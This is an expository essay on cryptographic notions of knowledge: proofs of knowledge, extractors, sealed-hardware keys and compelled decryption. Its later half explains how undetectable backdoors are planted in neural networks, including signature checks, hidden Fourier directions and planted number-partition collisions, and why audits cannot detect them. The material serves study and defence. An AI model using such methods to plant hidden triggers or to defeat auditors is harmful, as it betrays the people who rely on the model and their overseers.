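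Anyone can reverse this step by trying the eleven exponents. With large numbers, this becomes the discrete logarithm problem, which no known method solves efficiently on an ordinary computer. Schnorr proposed a modulus of at least 512 bits and a cycle length of at least 140 bits, so that the best methods of 1991 would need about 2⁷² steps. He warned that the modulus might soon have to grow, and it has since grown. The public number determines the secret at any size, so by the containment definition everyone who has seen the 13 knows the 7.

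To log in, the user's device acts as the prover:

1. The prover picks a random number, r = 3, and sends the commitment 2³ = 8.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge between 0 and 10, say 4.
3. The prover replies with r plus the challenge times x. That is 3 + 4 × 7 = 31, which leaves 9 modulo 11.

The verifier then compares 2⁹ with 8 × 13⁴. Both leave a remainder of 6 when divided by 23, so the verifier accepts. They match because 2⁷ leaves a remainder of 13, so 8 × 13⁴ leaves the same remainder as 2³ × 2²⁸ = 2³¹, which leaves the same remainder as 2⁹.

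An impostor can pass by guessing the challenge. An impostor who expects a 4 can choose the reply first, say 5, and work backwards to the commitment that fits it, which is 12. (Both 2⁵ and 12 × 13⁴ leave a remainder of 9.) If the verifier sends any other challenge, the impostor has no answer ready. This works one time in 11 here. With 40-bit challenges, which Schnorr thought might be enough for logins, it works about one time in a trillion.

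The same trick makes a recording of the session worthless as evidence. Anyone could write down 12, 4 and 5 without knowing x, and these numbers look just like the record of an honest session, such as 8, 4 and 9. The verifier has reason to be convinced only because it received the commitment before choosing the challenge. Someone who reads the transcript later sees the same numbers but has no such reason.

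### Rewinding

The extractor takes the protocol further than the verifier can. It lets the prover send its commitment of 8, sends the challenge 4, and receives 9. Then it restores the prover to the state it was in just after the commitment and sends the challenge 9 instead. The prover still has r = 3, so it replies with 3 + 9 × 7 = 66, which leaves 0. Both replies pass the verifier's check, and subtracting one from the other removes r:

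9 − 0 = (4 − 9) · x (mod 11).

Working modulo 11, 4 − 9 = −5 ≡ 6, so x = 9/6. Dividing by 6 is the same as multiplying by 2, because 6 × 2 = 12 ≡ 1. The secret x is therefore 9 × 2 = 18 ≡ 7.

This works for any machine that can answer two challenges after the same commitment, however it arrives at the answers. The number 7 never has to appear in its memory. Damgård (2010) points out in *On Σ-protocols* that a definition based on memory would make it hard to say whether information encoded somewhere in the machine's program was really there. The extractor avoids this problem because, as Damgård writes, if you can pull the information out of a machine, "it must somehow have been in there".

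An ordinary verifier can't rewind the prover. It gets one reply for each commitment, and the next session starts with a fresh r. If it could rewind, it would learn x and could log in as the user. Sony exposed its signing key in a similar way by signing PlayStation 3 software with a related scheme but using the same "random" number every time. In December 2010 a group of hackers showed that two such signatures were enough to compute the key.

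The cryptographic definition specifies a privileged observer that runs efficiently, sees only the machine's messages, and can restart the machine from a saved state. This observer can easily get the prover's secret, but the verifier must not be able to, or the protocol would be useless for logging in.

Whether anyone can rewind a machine as the extractor does depends on the machine. Smart card designers try to prevent this. But anyone who holds a language model's weights can run the model to some point, ask one question, then return to that point and ask another. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so cryptographers had to invent other forms of rewinding for quantum machines, and these cover fewer protocols.

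### The formal condition

A real prover may succeed only some of the time, and a definition has to cover that case too. Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, gave the version that became standard. Each proof concerns a public statement, such as "13 is a power of 2", and a witness, which here is the exponent 7. Let n be the length of the statement, and let p be the probability that a particular prover convinces the verifier of it. A protocol is a proof of knowledge with knowledge error κ if it meets two conditions. Some prover must be able to convince the verifier of every true statement without fail. And there must be a single extractor that, for every prover and every true statement with p > κ, outputs a witness within an expected number of steps of at most

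n^c / (p − κ),

where c is a constant and each message from the prover counts as one step.

The knowledge error κ is roughly the success rate a prover can reach without knowing the witness, which is 1/11 in the small example. For a prover that succeeds half the time, 1/(p − κ) is about 2.4. For one that succeeds 10% of the time, it is 110, so the extractor may take about 45 times as long. If the prover succeeds 1/11 of the time or less, the definition does not require that the witness can be extracted.

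Damgård proves the bound for a whole class of protocols that includes Schnorr's, using a counting argument. The argument uses a table with one row for each set of random choices the prover might make and one column for each challenge. A cell is marked if the prover would pass. Suppose the table has 1,000 rows and 11 columns, or 11,000 cells. An impostor who can answer only one challenge in each row has 1,000 marked cells, a success rate of exactly 1/11, and no amount of rewinding produces two good replies from the same row. A prover with a 10% success rate has 1,100 marked cells, so some rows must contain at least two, and the extractor searches for one of these rows. They can become very rare as the success rate p approaches κ, so the time limit has to grow.

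Repeating the protocol lowers the knowledge error. After ten sequential rounds, the error in the small example falls to about one in 26 billion.

Bellare and Goldreich wrote their definition because the earlier ones guaranteed nothing about provers that succeed very rarely. In their example, Alice sends Bob the solution to a puzzle only if he first proves that he already has it, so she never tells him anything new. Proving this rigorously requires simulating Alice's side without her help, by running the extractor on Bob whenever he convinces her. If κ is zero and Bob convinces her with probability p, the extractor takes at most n^c/p steps on average each time it runs. Since it runs with probability p, it adds at most p × n^c/p = n^c steps to the simulation's average running time, however small p is. Under the earlier definitions, an extractor might not exist for a Bob who rarely succeeds,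 so the argument fails. Bellare and Goldreich's definition limits only the average running time, but Goldreich later offered a variant with a strict limit in *Strong Proofs of Knowledge*.

The definition also requires one extractor to work for every prover and every statement. This rules out a program with the key written into it, which was enough for L-knowledge, because no program of fixed length can contain the secrets of all possible users. The extractor is an explicit procedure, so an elicitor doesn't have to search for it. The definition therefore limits search cost as well as description cost.

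This definition leaves some machines unclassified. A machine that never replies has p = 0, so the condition doesn't apply to it, even if the secret sits in plain text in its memory. Bellare and Goldreich accepted this. They wanted to capture the knowledge that a prover demonstrates to the outside, so they gave the extractor neither the prover's private inputs nor its random choices. Earlier definitions had given it one or both. Leaving silent machines unclassified is a serious limitation for studying latent knowledge, because the interesting models are those that don't give the answer when asked. We can conclude that a model knows the secret if it passes such a proof, but a model that fails may still know it.

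The definition puts no limit on the prover's computing power. Bellare and Goldreich reject the view, common in earlier papers, that it is meaningless to talk about what an unlimited machine knows. Under their definition, such a machine may know facts that nobody could deduce in double exponential time. Only the extractor has to be efficient, and the prover's work does not count toward the extractor's running time.

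### Extraction defeated by obfuscation

Rewinding works by sending the prover a different challenge, so it can't be used when the prover sends a single message and receives no challenge. For such cases, Damgård proposed in 1992 to assume that extraction is possible. Suppose a program receives the numbers 2 and 13 and outputs 8 and 12, which are 2³ and 13³ modulo 23. The only apparent way to produce such a matching pair is to choose an exponent and raise both numbers to it. Damgård's assumption is that, when the numbers are realistically large, every efficient program that outputs such pairs has an efficient extractor that can find the exponent.

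This extractor may depend on the program's code, and nobody has to say how to build it. So the assumption again requires only that some procedure exists for each program, rather than a single extractor that works for all of them. Later cryptographers generalised this assumption to extractable one-way functions. Any program that outputs a value of such a function must "know" an input that produces it, meaning that an extractor given the program's inputs and random choices can find one.

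In *On the Existence of Extractable One-Way Functions*, Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2016) show that whether such functions can exist depends on what else the program has received. In practice, a program may receive data, called auxiliary input, from other parts of a larger system after the extractor has been fixed. The extractor receives the same data, but the data may be an obfuscated program.

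Suppose someone picks a secret key k and writes a short program that takes a public index e, which selects one function f from a family of one-way functions. The program computes a random-looking number u from k and e, then outputs f(u). The programmer obfuscates the program and gives it to a machine, which runs it on e and outputs the result, always a valid value of f. For the function to count as extractable, an extractor given e and the obfuscated program would have to find u or another input with the same output.

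Bitansky and colleagues prove that no efficient extractor can do this if indistinguishability obfuscation exists. With such obfuscation, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient observer can tell their obfuscated versions apart. The proof compares the author's program with a second one that behaves identically. The second program stores the finished value f(u) for the index e. For every other index, it uses a modified key that doesn't work at e and reveals nothing about u.

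If an extractor could find an input from the first program, it would have to succeed about as often with the second, because otherwise its success rate would distinguish the two. But the second program contains no information about u except the value f(u), so the extractor would be inverting a one-way function, which by definition no efficient program can do.

The definitions give different results for this example. A machine that runs the first program always computes u and uses it to produce the output, while a machine that runs the second never computes u for this index. Under a use-based definition, only the first machine could count as knowing u, but no efficient observer can tell which machine it is looking at. The author, who holds k, can compute u quickly.

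The result assumes that obfuscation is possible. When Bitansky and colleagues wrote, the candidate obfuscators required strong assumptions, but in 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai built one from assumptions that cryptographers had studied for longer. The result also applies only to auxiliary input of unbounded length. If that length is capped in advance, Bitansky and colleagues can use some further assumptions to construct extractable one-way functions with an explicit extractor, however long the program runs.

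Obfuscation does not protect the secret x in a machine that answers Schnorr's challenges, because the extractor for that protocol never reads the code. Correct replies to two different challenges on the same commitment reveal x, however scrambled the program is. Someone trying to elicit a secret from an obfuscated network therefore has some hope if the network's answers together determine the secret, and much less if the secret affects only values that are hard to reverse.

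### A key that its owner cannot read

Some chips contain a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that runs a program and hides its data even from the chip's owner. *Complete Knowledge*, by Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, uses such a chip to separate the ability to use a key from the ability to use it without restriction, which proofs of knowledge treat as one. Alice generates her voting key inside the sealed area, under a program that signs a ballot only if it is for Bob. She can then sell her vote to Mallory with a guarantee, because even she can't use the key to vote for anyone else. The same program may let her use the key freely for everything except voting. The paper calls a key encumbered if its holder can use it only under certain conditions.

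Alice can still pass a proof of knowledge, because the chip answers the challenges for her. If we treat Alice and the chip as one machine, the extractor could rewind it and compute the key, so by the definition the machine knows the key. But Alice can't save and restore the chip's state, so she can't extract the key any more than an ordinary verifier can. Kelkar and colleagues conclude that neither she nor anyone else truly knows it.

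Cryptographers had long taken for granted that using a key means knowing it. Syverson (1990), in *A Logic for the Analysis of Cryptographic Protocols*, distinguishes knowing that a certain key is Saul's from knowing the key itself, which means being able to recognise or produce it. He treats someone's ability to decrypt a message as evidence that they know the key itself, reasoning that a person who used the key must have known it. This inference fails when the key is sealed in a chip, because the person holding the chip can use the key without being able to recognise or produce it.

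Kelkar and colleagues propose a stronger requirement, a proof of complete knowledge, which a prover can complete only if the secret passes through a channel that the prover can eavesdrop on. They built two versions. In one, a sealed chip runs a program that will show the key to its owner on demand, and the chip certifies this to the verifier. This version is secure only if nobody can run one sealed environment inside another, and researchers have found serious flaws in a widely used make of such chips. In the other version, the prover has to solve a computational puzzle within a time limit, using a specialised chip made for mining cryptocurrency. These chips accept only unencrypted input, and solving the puzzle reveals the key to the prover with high probability. Alice could then vote as she liked without Mallory finding out, so Mallory would have no reason to buy her vote.

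Two strangers who each hold one key can jointly compute an ordinary proof that "the prover" knows both, without either learning the other's key. The stronger notion, a proof of complete knowledge, shows that one party has access to both keys if the proof covers them together. People in cryptocurrency markets may want to use such a proof to show that a payment only moved money between their own accounts.

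Some private messaging systems let both participants forge a transcript, so that neither can prove to an outsider what the other wrote. But if Alice keeps her key in a sealed chip that prevents her from forging messages, she can show a judge that she was unable to fake Bob's, and Bob loses his deniability without noticing. In *Liquefaction*, Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) have since built a wallet platform that systematically breaks the assumption that one person or entity controls each cryptocurrency key.

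### Compelled decryption

US courts face a version of the same question when they consider ordering a suspect to unlock an encrypted device. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves, and an act can be testimony. Someone who produces a plane ticket in response to a subpoena confirms that the ticket exists, that they had it, and that it is genuine. Under the foregone conclusion doctrine, which dates from *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the government may compel such an act if it already knows everything the act would confirm, so a court has to decide what the government knows.

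*How a cryptographic definition of "knowledge" can help us understand the Fifth Amendment and compelled decryption* (Scheffler, 2021) applies the cryptographers' definition. The government knows that a ticket exists if it could produce the ticket, even if it hasn't fetched it, for instance because a friend has testified that it is in a certain desk drawer. For the underlying research, Scheffler and Mayank Varia reviewed every Supreme Court case about this kind of implicit testimony and a couple of dozen from the circuit courts. All the cases about ordinary subpoenas, such as those for paper documents, fitted the definition.

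Courts applied no single rule in the encryption cases. Some held that the government could compel nothing, some that it could demand even the password, and others that it could demand the decrypted contents once it had shown that the suspect knew the password. Under Scheffler's approach, an unencrypted backup of the files would be enough to justify an order for their contents, and a witness who had seen a particular file would probably be enough to justify an order for that file. The government could not compel a suspect to produce the password itself or documents that it does not know exist. Scheffler said in the Hariri Institute article *Could math change the law?*, "If the government knows something, they ought to be able to simulate it". Goldwasser and colleagues applied the same test to the reporter at the typewriter.

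In *Compelled Decryption and the Privilege Against Self-Incrimination*, the legal scholar Orin Kerr defends a rule that is more favourable to the government. He argues that the Fifth Amendment is no barrier if the government has independent knowledge that the suspect knows the password. His rule differs from Scheffler's mainly in what the government has to know, rather than in what knowledge is. Suppose the police watched a suspect unlock a laptop but have no idea what is on it. Kerr's rule would allow the order, but Scheffler's would not, because the police could not produce any of the files themselves.

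Defining knowledge as containment would make the doctrine useless here, because police who had seized an encrypted disk would already know which files exist, and the government could always compel decryption. Under a definition based on the computation needed to extract information, taken literally, the government would know the files if the password were weak enough for police to guess overnight, although police who could guess it would not need an order.

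Scheffler's definition agrees with earlier cases, which is some evidence for it, but those cases involved no encryption, and Scheffler accepts that other methods would probably give different results. Cohen, Scheffler and Varia (2022) have since proposed a formal framework in *Can the Government Compel Decryption?*. They call a method that would cover every possible act the "Holy Grail" of this work, and aim for something narrower.

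Cohen and Park (2018), in *Compelled Decryption and the Fifth Amendment*, varied the technology that courts had assumed and found that technical details can also change the legal result. Scheffler and Varia (2021), in *Protecting Cryptography Against Compelled Self-Incrimination*, designed cryptographic schemes that provably withstand compelled disclosure. With sealed hardware, an owner in Alice's position could obey an order to unlock a device but not an order to state the key, because the owner can't read it. The same is already true of fingerprints, which people can use to open a phone but can't recite. Courts have generally given fingerprints less protection than passwords, though at least one court has argued for treating a fingerprint used to log in differently from other fingerprints.

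## Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

The verifier in Schnorr's login protocol can recognise a correct reply but can't produce one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, built the same asymmetry into a neural network. (Shafi Goldwasser also co-wrote the 1985 paper on zero-knowledge proofs.)

In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier, a network that sorts its inputs into classes. Here it sorts loan applications into those to approve and those to reject. The company delivers a network that works as well as the bank asked, but keeps a secret backdoor key. With the key, the company can alter a few insignificant details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the network gives whatever answer the company wants. The altered application is a trigger, and the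 company can sell triggers to people who want loans.

### What it means for a backdoor to be undetectable

Honest training also produces networks that a small change to the input can fool. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples, and finding one doesn't show that anybody planted a backdoor. So Goldwasser and colleagues don't ask whether a test can catch one particular network. They compare two ways of making networks. An honest training procedure produces a network h, and a dishonest one produces a network h′ together with a backdoor key. Both procedures use random numbers, so each gives a whole distribution of possible networks. A test A examines a network and outputs 1 if it finds the network suspicious. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A, the difference

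| Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h′) = 1] |

is negligible. This means that the difference eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other such fraction as n grows, where n is the number that sets the length of the keys.

Suppose a test flags 5% of honest networks and 5.1% of backdoored ones, a difference of 0.001. A tester who is given a network that is equally likely to be either kind, and who guesses based on the test result, will be right 50.05% of the time.

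A backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for every efficient test that can only send the network inputs and see its outputs. It is white-box undetectable if this holds even for tests that receive the architecture and every weight. In both cases, the backdoored networks must be about as accurate as the honest ones, because otherwise a test could tell them apart by measuring accuracy. Triggers must also be extremely rare among ordinary applications, or the bank would come across them.

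The definition does not apply to a single finished network, because a test that always gives the same answer could be right about that one. As with usable information, the difficulty arises because the company draws a fresh key that the tester doesn't have. A tester with the key could alter one application and see the network's answer change, so undetectability is by definition relative to the observer.

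White-box undetectability would also limit what auditors can certify. Suppose a training method produces only robust networks, which no small change to an input can fool, and an efficient test certifies them as robust. If somebody can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor for that training method, the test will also certify the backdoored networks, because a test that rejected them would detect the backdoor. Yet a small change to any input can fool those networks.

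### A network that can check a signature

The first construction uses digital signatures. A signer generates a secret signing key and a public verification key. The signer can sign any message with the signing key, and anyone can use the verification key to check whether a message's signature is valid. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. Cryptographers can build such schemes from any one-way function, so this backdoor needs only the most basic assumption in cryptography, that one-way functions exist.

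The company adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. The resulting network treats part of each application as a message and some of the insignificant details as a possible signature. If the signature is invalid, as it is for practically every application, the network returns the classifier's answer. If it is valid, the network returns the answer specified in the message instead. The company keeps the signing key, and the network contains only the verification key.

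Suppose the bank sends the network a million test applications. The original classifier and the backdoored network give the same answers unless one of the applications carries a valid signature. An efficient tester who could produce such an application would have broken the signature scheme, so the backdoor is black-box undetectable.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show that even a tester who can read the backdoored network's weights can't efficiently find an input on which it differs from the original. But such a tester may well see that the network contains a signature check, since the construction isn't designed to hide it. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, say the check is easy to discover by inspecting the weights.

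A simpler backdoor, without a signature, checks whether the input fits a secret pattern of n bits. A randomly chosen pattern fits any given input with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so tests on ordinary data would miss the backdoor. But anyone who reads the pattern in the weights can alter an input to fit it. With a signature, the weights instead contain a verification key, which lets a reader recognise triggers but not make them. The stored hashes in the access-code example could also be used to check an answer without producing it, but each code needed its own hash, whereas one verification key covers any number of applications.

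Even if a hundred customers confessed and showed the bank their triggers, this wouldn't help the bank make another. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability and define it by comparing two attackers. One has only the network, while the other can also request triggers for applications of its choice. The backdoor is non-replicable if the requests give practically no advantage in finding a new pair of similar inputs that get different answers. The definition has to be comparative because the original classifier may have adversarial examples of its own, which either attacker could find.

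The proof shows that an attacker doesn't need the requested triggers. It can generate its own signing and verification keys and put the new verification key in its copy of the network. It can then make any number of triggers for the modified copy and run the other attacker's method on them. The method can't produce a new application with a valid signature, because that would require forging a signature. Any adversarial example it finds must therefore work without a signature, so it also works on the original network.

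### What the signature network knows

We can ask four questions about what this network knows. The last column of the table shows how hard each one is to answer for somebody who has access to the network but not the signing key.

| Question | Containment | Use | Cost without the signing key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the network have a backdoor? | Knows | Does not know | Small with white-box access, out of reach with black-box access |
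| Is this application a trigger? | Knows | Depends on whose goals count | Small |
| How can one turn this application into a trigger? | Knows | Does not know | Out of reach even with white-box access |
| What will the network answer to this trigger? | Knows | Depends on whose goals count | Small |

Under the containment definition, the network knows all four answers. The verification key determines which signatures are valid, so a reasoner with unlimited time could read the key and try every possible signature until one passed. This definition doesn't distinguish the bank, which has the network, from the company, which can also sell approvals.

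By the use-based criteria, the network doesn't know that it has a backdoor, much as a person can have a blood type without knowing it. These criteria require some feature of the computation to correlate with the fact. But the network has the backdoor on every input, so nothing in the computation can vary with that fact.

It is less clear whether the network knows which applications are triggers. It checks on every input whether the signature is valid, and its answer depends on the result. This looks like tacit knowledge on the view Budding defends, because an internal structure guides the behaviour. But Christiano and colleagues also require that the structure reduce the model's loss. Ordinary applications don't carry valid signatures, so the check never affects the loss on them. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that, for the same reason, further training on ordinary data leaves most natural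 versions of the check intact.

The answer changes if we measure performance by the company's goals. Triggered applications then count as part of the task, and the network succeeds on them only because of the check. So a use-based definition can depend on whose goals we choose, even when all observers have the same access and computing power. The original criteria don't cover this case because they rely on a single loss that everyone agrees on.

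Recognising a trigger takes little computation for anyone who has read the verification key, because they can run the signature check on a given application. If an observer with black-box access suspects an application, they can change one digit of the possible signature and see whether the answer changes, which is useful for detecting triggers at run time.

Making a trigger without the signing key means forging a signature, so the search cost is infeasibly high. The description cost is low, because a program containing the signing key is short and fast. For the encrypted table, a similar program was a reason to say that the network knew the facts, because the program had to get them from the weights. A program that signs applications would work just as well without the network. If knowledge requires that a procedure do much worse without the model, then the company has the ability to make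 triggers and the network doesn't, even by description cost.

Anyone can run the network on a given trigger to see its answer. But the weights don't determine which answers the company will request next year, so the network doesn't know this under any definition.

### A direction hidden in random weights

The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who can read every weight. It applies to a simple kind of network that uses random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer. Each unit in that layer multiplies the input numbers by a list of weights g, adds the results and a random shift b, and takes a cosine:

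feature = cos(2π(g · x + b)).

The weights g are random and stay fixed. Training only sets how much each feature counts in the final sum, whose sign gives the answer.

An honest trainer draws the weights g from a normal distribution. The dishonest company first picks a secret direction s, its backdoor key. It then draws weights that look normally distributed but for which g · s is always very close to a whole number plus one half, such as 3.5 or −1.5. Adding s to an application therefore shifts every cosine by a whole number of periods plus half a period, which reverses its sign. Since every feature changes sign, so does their sum, and the network gives the opposite answer. This happens however training weighted the features, so even a training method designed for robustness gives no protection.

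Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* pictures the two distributions as shapes in space, where each point is a list of weights. The honest weights form a fuzzy ball. The company's weights form a stack of thin pancakes that looks like the same ball from every side but one. In three dimensions, an observer could find that side by walking around the stack, but a space with thousands of dimensions has far too many directions to try.

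Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient test can tell the two kinds of network apart. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in many dimensions, and the problems involve finding or estimating its shortest vectors. The proof assumes that for at least one of two such problems, no efficient quantum algorithm works on every lattice. It builds on work by Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang, who showed that a method for recognising the pancakes would also solve the hardest cases of these problems.

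Guo and colleagues lacked this kind of guarantee for networks hidden inside other networks. Here, a test that worked on a noticeable fraction of the networks the company produces would be enough to contradict the assumption.

The company tampers only with the random numbers. It can run exactly the training procedure the bank prescribed on the bank's data, and can prove that it did so. Showing the bank the random numbers doesn't expose the backdoor, because they look as random as numbers drawn honestly. To prevent this, the bank would have to supply the numbers itself or make sure in some other way that the company didn't choose them.

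The four questions have different answers for this network. No efficient observer without the key can tell that it has a backdoor, even by reading the weights. The weights do determine the secret direction, so the network still knows it in the containment sense. Removing even that trace requires a statistically undetectable backdoor. Nothing in the network checks for triggers, and an altered application passes through the same cosines as any other. So in the use sense, the network doesn't know which inputs are triggers, no matter whose goals we consider.

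Here too, an observer who can recognise triggers can also make them, and vice versa. Someone who sees an application before and after the company altered it can subtract one from the other to obtain s. Adding s to any other application then reverses the network's answer to that one too. For this observer, finding a trigger takes one subtraction instead of solving a hard lattice problem. This backdoor is white-box undetectable but replicable, unlike the signature backdoor, which is visible in the weights but non-replicable. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor for a natural training method could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

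### What the hidden direction is worth

An undetectable backdoor isn't necessarily useful to its owner. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their backdoor needs much smaller changes to the input than natural adversarial examples do. For an input of d numbers, they compared a change of about d^ε for the backdoor, where ε can be any small positive number, with about √d for natural adversarial examples. If d is 10,000 and ε is 0.1, that is about 2.5 against 100. But the √d figure comes from theorems that limit how far a typical input can be from the point where a classifier's answer changes, so a particular classifier may be far easier to fool.

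The Fourier-feature network is such a case. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) measure a backdoor's strength by comparing the best result an efficient attacker can get without the key to the result the key gives. A strength above 1 means the key helps. They report a strength below 1 for the Fourier-feature backdoor, so someone without the key can efficiently get a better result than the key gives. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing this out.

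A rough calculation suggests why. The secret direction has a length of at least 2. But the weights are typically about 1 in size, so raising a single input number by one half shifts most of the cosines by a sizeable part of a period, each by a different amount. The new features are almost unrelated to the old ones, and the answer may well change. Anyone can try a few such changes and see which ones change the answer.

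This weakness doesn't affect the proof of undetectability, because a tester still can't tell whether the company planted a direction. But it does change the answer to how a decision can be reversed. The company's particular method stays hidden, while other methods that work at least as well take little computation for anyone. A definition of knowledge based on the computation required therefore has to specify whether it concerns the secret direction or any change that reverses the answer. For the signature backdoor, the usefulness of the key depends on the classifier. If the classifier has no adversarial examples of its own, nobody without the signing key can efficiently find an input that fools the backdoored network.

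The bank may also be able to neutralise a backdoor that it can't detect. One way is to add random noise to each application several times and average the network's answers, so that two very similar applications get similar results. In Quanta Magazine, Or Zamir, a co-author of the 2022 paper, compared this approach to using hand sanitiser, which works whether or not you know that your hands are dirty. But the noise has to be larger than the company's alterations, and more noise makes the network less accurate. A company that knows how much noise the bank will add can plan for larger alterations.

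### Other assumptions and larger networks

Both constructions rest on unproved assumptions. The lattice assumption is fairly standard, since much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers depends on similar ones. Anthropic's quantum algorithm of November 2026 improves on earlier lattice methods only at enormous sizes. Because undetectability is a claim about what happens as sizes grow, such a result could matter more for this theorem than for encryption in practice. But an algorithm would undermine the theorem's assumption only if it could efficiently solve both of the underlying problems for every lattice.

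The white-box proofs also cover only networks with a single hidden layer. Besides the Fourier-feature network, Goldwasser and colleagues treat one other simple type, under a different assumption. Modern networks have many layers, and training adjusts all of them, which might erase a pattern in the initial random numbers. Aleksander Mądry, a machine learning researcher at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that proving results becomes much harder with more layers.

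Two papers from May 2026 extend the approach to larger image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove that no efficient test can distinguish their backdoored network from a clean one with random noise added to its weights. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that no efficient test can distinguish theirs from a network trained in the usual way. They object that training does not naturally produce the noisy networks used in the other paper's comparison.

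*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) uses obfuscation to build a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. The construction works for any training method that ends by obfuscating the network. The result is purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the honest networks in the comparison must also contain obfuscated programs. A bank that expected a network it could read would have reason to be suspicious if it received an obfuscated one.

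## A backdoor that leaves almost no statistical trace

An observer with unlimited computing power could detect the hidden direction in the Fourier-feature network, because the weights line up along it in a way that honestly trained weights don't. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues described a backdoor that even this observer would usually miss, because honestly trained networks of the same type already contain secrets much like the one the trainer plants.

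### Balancing a list of numbers

The idea is easiest to see in one dimension. Take a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, each typically about 1 in size, and put a plus or a minus in front of each so that the total is as close to zero as possible. For 20 numbers there are 2²⁰ (about a million) ways to choose the signs, and a computer can try them all in under a second. The best choice typically leaves a total of about 0.00001.

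For 200 numbers, the best choice of signs leaves a total of about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁹, but there are about 10⁶⁰ choices to search. Splitting the list in half and matching the totals of the two halves still takes around 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Narendra Karmarkar and Richard Karp published the best efficient method known in 1982. It repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference, which amounts to giving them opposite signs. On the list 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 it ends with a total of 2, although 8 + 7 − 6 − 5 − 4 is zero.

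For n numbers, the smallest possible total is around 2⁻ⁿ, while Karmarkar and Karp's method reaches only about 2 to the power −log² n, up to a constant in the exponent. When n doubles from 200 to 400, log² n rises only from 58 to 75. In *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025) prove that no efficient method can do much better if certain lattice problems are as hard as they seem. Under that assumption, none can reach 2 to the power −(log n)^(3+ε), for any ε above zero.

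Now suppose someone picks the 200 signs first, then draws 200 ordinary random numbers and works out the signed total, which is typically about 14 in size. They can bring the total to zero, or to any tiny value they choose, by shifting each number up or down, depending on its sign, by about a two-hundredth of that total, or 0.07. The list still looks random, and they have a solution without having searched for one.

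How easily this solution can be detected depends on how small its total is. If the person aims for a total below 10⁻⁵⁰, a list of 200 numbers with no planted solution has roughly 900 million sign choices that do at least as well. An observer with unlimited time could find them all and still not know whether anybody had planted one. But a list with no planted solution practically never has a sign choice with a total below 10⁻⁹⁰, so finding one would reveal the planting. Kızıldağ studied these extreme solutions, with totals of around 3⁻ⁿ for a list of n numbers, in *Planted Random Number Partitioning Problem* (2023). Exhaustive search detects them, but Kızıldağ conjectures that no efficient test can.

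### From a list to a network

A network's first layer typically computes weighted sums of its inputs. If it computes m sums of n inputs, each sum has its own list of n weights. The trainer picks one set of n signs, called z, and draws all m lists so that z nearly balances every one of them. The theorem covers networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer has far fewer sums than inputs. Its weights are independent draws from a normal distribution, and training never changes them.
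- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by more than fixed factors.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 255.

Random first layers are a standard way to compress data because they roughly preserve the distances between typical inputs. The whole-number condition makes the problem hard. If a layer turns 784 inputs into 256 sums, ordinary linear algebra can find at least 528 independent directions in which the inputs can move without changing any sum, but a step in such a direction almost never consists of small whole numbers.

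The condition on later layers ensures that inputs can come close together only in the first layer, where the proof applies. It rules out the popular ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, but allows a "leaky" version that multiplies them by 0.01. It also rules out most classifiers, since a layer that reduces hundreds of numbers to ten class scores gives many different inputs the same scores.

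Two different inputs x and x′ are a δ-colliding pair for a network M if

‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ,

where the bars stand for ordinary Euclidean distance. The trainer can find a partner for any input x by adding z to it, which raises or lowers every entry by 1. A typical change of this kind would move each first-layer sum by about √n, or 28 for an image of 784 pixels. Adding z hardly moves the sums at all, so the later layers receive almost the same numbers as before. The 2022 backdoors let a small change in the input produce a different answer, whereas this one lets a comparatively large change leave the output almost untouched. Someone could use it to slip an altered image past a system that looks for differences.

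The strength of the backdoor is the ratio

(smallest output distance an efficient attacker without z can reach) / (largest output distance between any x and x + z).

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a trainer can add such a backdoor to any efficient training procedure that meets the three conditions. Up to logarithmic factors, the backdoored networks differ from honest ones by a total variation distance of at most about √(m/n), and the strength is at least about

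2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)).

β is the most that the later layers can stretch a distance, divided by the least. With 10,000 inputs and 100 sums, 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰ and √(nm) is 1,000, so the strength is around 10²⁷/β, ignoring constants. Adding depth reduces the guaranteed strength because each leaky layer can multiply β by 100. Ten such layers would reduce it to about 10⁷.

The bound on the strength rests on an unproved assumption, unlike the bound on the total variation distance. An attacker who found a colliding pair could subtract one input from the other to get a list of small whole numbers that nearly balances the first layer. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan had shown how to turn a method for finding such lists into one for finding short vectors in any lattice.

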